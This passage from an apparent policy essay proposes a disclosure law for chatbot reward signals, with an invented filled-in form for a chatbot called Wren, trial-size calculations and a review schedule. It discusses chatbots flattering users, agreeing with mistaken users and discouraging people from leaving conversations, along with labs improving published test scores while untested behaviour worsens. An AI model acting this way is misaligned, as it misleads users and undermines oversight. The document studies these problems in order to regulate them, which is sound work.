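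6. "File one standard form for each version." Under California's AB 2013, OpenAI described all its systems in a single short document. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and one website for all the filings. The regulator will have to keep revising the form as training methods change.
7. "The executive responsible for the release must certify, after reasonable inquiry, that the form is accurate and complete." Some chief executives first focused on their companies' total pollution when they had to sign for it. The risk is that a nervous executive will prefer vague answers, which is another reason to count those as missing.

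The second revision needs a formula for a signal's share of influence. One way to calculate it is:

share of signal 1 = w₁g₁ / (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …)

Here w is a signal's weight and g is the typical gap between the scores it gives to two answers to the same question. In the version of the café example with approval scored out of 10, the weights were 0.1 on approval and 0.9 on helpfulness. The two answers differed by 4.5 on approval and 0.3 on helpfulness, so approval's share is:

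(0.1 × 4.5) / (0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.72 = 62.5 percent

The company can't change this result by changing the scale. If it records approval out of 1, the gap shrinks to 0.45, but the company then needs a weight of 1 to train the same model. In practice, it would average the gaps over several thousand real questions, and an auditor with the logs could repeat the calculation. The figure is less reliable when two signals usually rise and fall together.

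The form should not ask what harm the targets could cause. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can predict such harm reliably, and American securities law protects companies whose forecasts turn out to be wrong. Shen and colleagues advise giving a disclosure one clear purpose. If that purpose is to reduce flattery, questions about copyright and energy use should go in another law. Shen and colleagues also recommend that the law name one main enforcement agency, fund it adequately, and scale penalties to the size of the violation.

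### The form, filled in

Wren is an invented chatbot, and Holloway is the invented company that makes it.

| Item | Holloway's answer |
|---|---|
| Version | Wren 3.2, released March 4, 2028, trained on version 7 of the company's model specification |
| Signals that raised the score | Expert ratings of helpfulness, 40–60% of influence; users' thumbs-up clicks, 20–40% |
| Signals that lowered the score | False statements, 10–20%; excessive length, under 10% |
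| Metrics that helped decide which version shipped | Share of users who return the next day (the new version had to at least match the old one); cancelled subscriptions |
| Changes since Wren 3.1 | February 11, 2028: thumbs-up clicks rose from under 20% to 20–40% |
| Advertising revenue | No effect on training or choice of version |
| Engagement revenue | Affected the choice of version, through the return-visit minimum |
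| Test: agrees with a mistaken user | 9% of 3,000 conversations (Wren 3.1: 6% of 3,000) |
| Known problems not tested | Flattery in conversations of more than 50 messages |
| Notice in the chat window | "We train Wren partly to get thumbs-up clicks. In tests, it agreed with mistaken users 9 times in 100, up from 6." |
| Certified by | Chief product officer, March 3, 2028 |

According to Guha and colleagues, people can use information about an AI system both when they choose one and when they decide whether to follow its advice. Someone choosing a chatbot could compare Wren's 9 percent with the figure on a competitor's form, if both companies ran the same test. Someone already using Wren to check a tax calculation could avoid mentioning the answer they expect, or ask Wren to look for errors. They would only need to read the notice to do this, not understand reward signals.

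A researcher can tell from the table that the rise from 6 to 9 percent is too large to attribute to chance. With 3,000 conversations for each version, the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is about 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The rise came after thumbs-up clicks gained influence, which suggests that they caused it but doesn't prove it, because Holloway may have changed other things too. The researcher could ask for copies of both versions and run the long conversations that Holloway admits it didn't test.

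A regulator could ask Holloway for its training logs to check the 20–40 percent range, and for the launch minutes to see whether anyone objected to the higher rate of agreement. It couldn't punish Holloway for the 9 percent figure, because the rule sets no limit. But it could ask the chief product officer why the company shipped a version that did worse on the test, and the officer would have to answer knowing the figures are public.

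### Testing the notice on some users first

A regulator can show the notice to a random share of users before requiring it for everybody. *Attention, Search and Switching* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) describes trials in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority did this with savings accounts. Five firms randomly assigned about 130,000 customers to receive either the usual communications or one of several new versions. All of them were on a poor interest rate or about to have their rate cut. Switching took about 15 minutes and would have earned them £127 on average in the first year.

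Putting information about better rates on the front page of a letter raised switching from 3 to 6 percent, but similar information on the back had no effect. A form that the bank had filled in, which customers only had to sign and return, raised switching from 3 to 12 percent. Each trial involved a different firm and different customers, so comparisons between them are rough. Adams, Hunt and colleagues (2019) later analyzed the trials in *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* and found that the average disclosure raised switching only from 8.7 to 9.5 percent.

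The notices led people to switch to better accounts at the same bank but not at other banks. A chatbot notice may therefore help more if it comes with an easy way for people to change the chatbot they already use, such as a button marked "Give me franker answers". The trial should have three groups: one with no notice, one with only the notice, and one with the notice and the button.

The regulator then has to decide how many users to include. For two groups of equal size, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give this formula for the number in each:

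n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose 5 percent of users would switch without the notice (p₁) and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 6 percent (p₂). The average, p̄, is 5.5 percent. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (its power).

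n = (0.632 + 0.271)² / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

Smaller effects need far more people. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

| Rise the trial should detect | Users per group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 8% | 1,060 | Same gain as the front-page savings notice |
| 5% to 6% | 8,150 | – |
| 5% to 5.7% | 16,200 | About the gain from the average savings disclosure |
| 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 | – |

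Comparing two notice groups with the same control group creates two chances of a false positive. Correcting for that raises the number of users needed to detect a one-point rise to about 9,900 per group. If the trial loses track of a fifth of the users, it needs to start with about 12,300 per group, or 37,000 altogether. For a chatbot with 10 million users, that is less than half a percent of them.

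The 5 percent is an assumption, and the regulator should measure the real figure before setting the group sizes. In the savings trials, between 2.7 and 40 percent of customers switched without any new disclosure. If 40 percent of chatbot users would leave anyway, detecting a rise to 41 percent takes about 37,800 people per group. With millions of users available, the regulator could detect a rise too small to matter, so it should decide beforehand how large a rise would justify showing everyone a notice.

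The regulator also has to define switching. A company can see that somebody has stopped using its chatbot but not whether they have moved to another. The main trial could reasonably run for six months and count users as having switched if they have no conversations in the last 30 days. A smaller panel of volunteers could report which chatbots they use, since people who leave may choose one that flatters them more, and whether they checked important advice elsewhere. They could also do a task in which the chatbot supports a wrong answer, to see whether those with the notice are less likely to accept it. The notice could have the opposite effect, since disclosure made people more likely to follow bad advice in Sah and colleagues' dice experiments.

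The company should assign whole accounts to groups, so that a user doesn't see the notice one day and not the next. The analysis should include everyone assigned to see the notice, even those who never looked at it. The regulator, not the company, should choose the notice's wording and publish the analysis plan before the trial begins.

This trial can measure only the effect of the notice. All three groups use the same model, and anyone can read the company's form. If the rule leads Holloway to stop rewarding thumbs-up clicks, the control group benefits as much as the others and the trial shows no difference.

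### Measuring what labs do

There are too few large chatbot companies for a trial that randomly assigns some of them to disclose. If the rule covered six companies and all six chatbots flattered users less a year later, a single scandal could explain the change, because the companies copy one another's methods and read the same news. The probability of all six improving by chance would be 1 in 64 only if each was equally likely to improve or get worse, independently of the others.

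To measure the rule's effect, the regulator needs a record of how models behaved before it. That record should start early because companies may act before they have to disclose anything. Manufacturers, for example, promised to cut toxic pollution almost a year before their first figures were published. The law could require companies to keep a working copy of every model version released since the bill was introduced, along with its reward signals and launch metrics. An outside group could then run the same sycophancy test on each copy and plot the results by release date. An abrupt change soon after the rule was announced would be better evidence that the rule had an effect than a steady decline that began two years earlier.

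The regulator should also track some behavior that companies don't have to report. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) examined American nursing homes after the government began publishing report cards on them. The homes' scores improved on the measures in the report cards and got worse on measures that weren't included. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut back on staff or other resources for care, so they may have shifted their efforts toward what the public could see.

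For Wren, the published test could be agreement with mistaken users, and a private one could measure how often the chatbot discourages people from ending a conversation. Suppose that over two years the published rate falls from 9 to 5 percent while the private rate rises from 8 to 11 percent. An evaluator who treats the private test as a measure of what would have happened anyway will calculate the rule's effect like this:

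effect = (5 − 9) − (11 − 8) = −7 percentage points

That result may overstate the rule's benefit, because the rule may have caused the rise in the private rate. If it did, one kind of behavior improved by 4 points for users and another worsened by 3. The evaluator should report the two changes separately and check the companies' records for signs that they moved staff or training from one problem to the other. If both rates fall by the same amount, the rule may have made the companies more careful in general, or it may have done nothing while the whole industry improved. Comparing these companies with ones just below the size threshold could help distinguish the two explanations, as the comparison with smaller water utilities did.

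### Deciding in advance what would change the rule

A law should specify when it will be reviewed and which results would lead to a change, because once the results arrive, the companies, the regulator and the sponsors will all have reasons to interpret them favorably. The figures below are only starting points.

| Review | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | The notice makes people more likely to accept wrong answers | Withdraw the notice at once |
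| 6 months | The trial rules out a gain of even one point in switching, use of the button or checking advice | Drop the notice and keep the form |
| 1 year | More than a quarter of the answers are vague or missing | Repair: rewrite the questions and penalize non-answers |
| 2 years | Published test scores improve while private ones get worse | Repair: change the published tests regularly |
| 3 years | No change in targets or scores, and flattery does little measurable harm | Repeal |
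| 3 years | No change in targets or scores, and flattery does serious harm | Stronger rule: ban the use of return visits to choose versions, or impose a duty of care |

In the last two rows, the disclosure rule fails to change anything. The rule could be unnecessary or too weak, and the legislature can tell which only from evidence about harm. The evaluation therefore has to measure harm from the beginning, for example by following up with volunteers who asked a chatbot for medical or financial advice.

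The law should also expire after four years unless the legislature renews it. Otherwise it could survive disappointing results because nobody wants to spend time repealing it. But an expiry date gives companies a reason to behave well until the vote, so the outside group should continue its tests for at least a year afterward, whatever the legislature decides.
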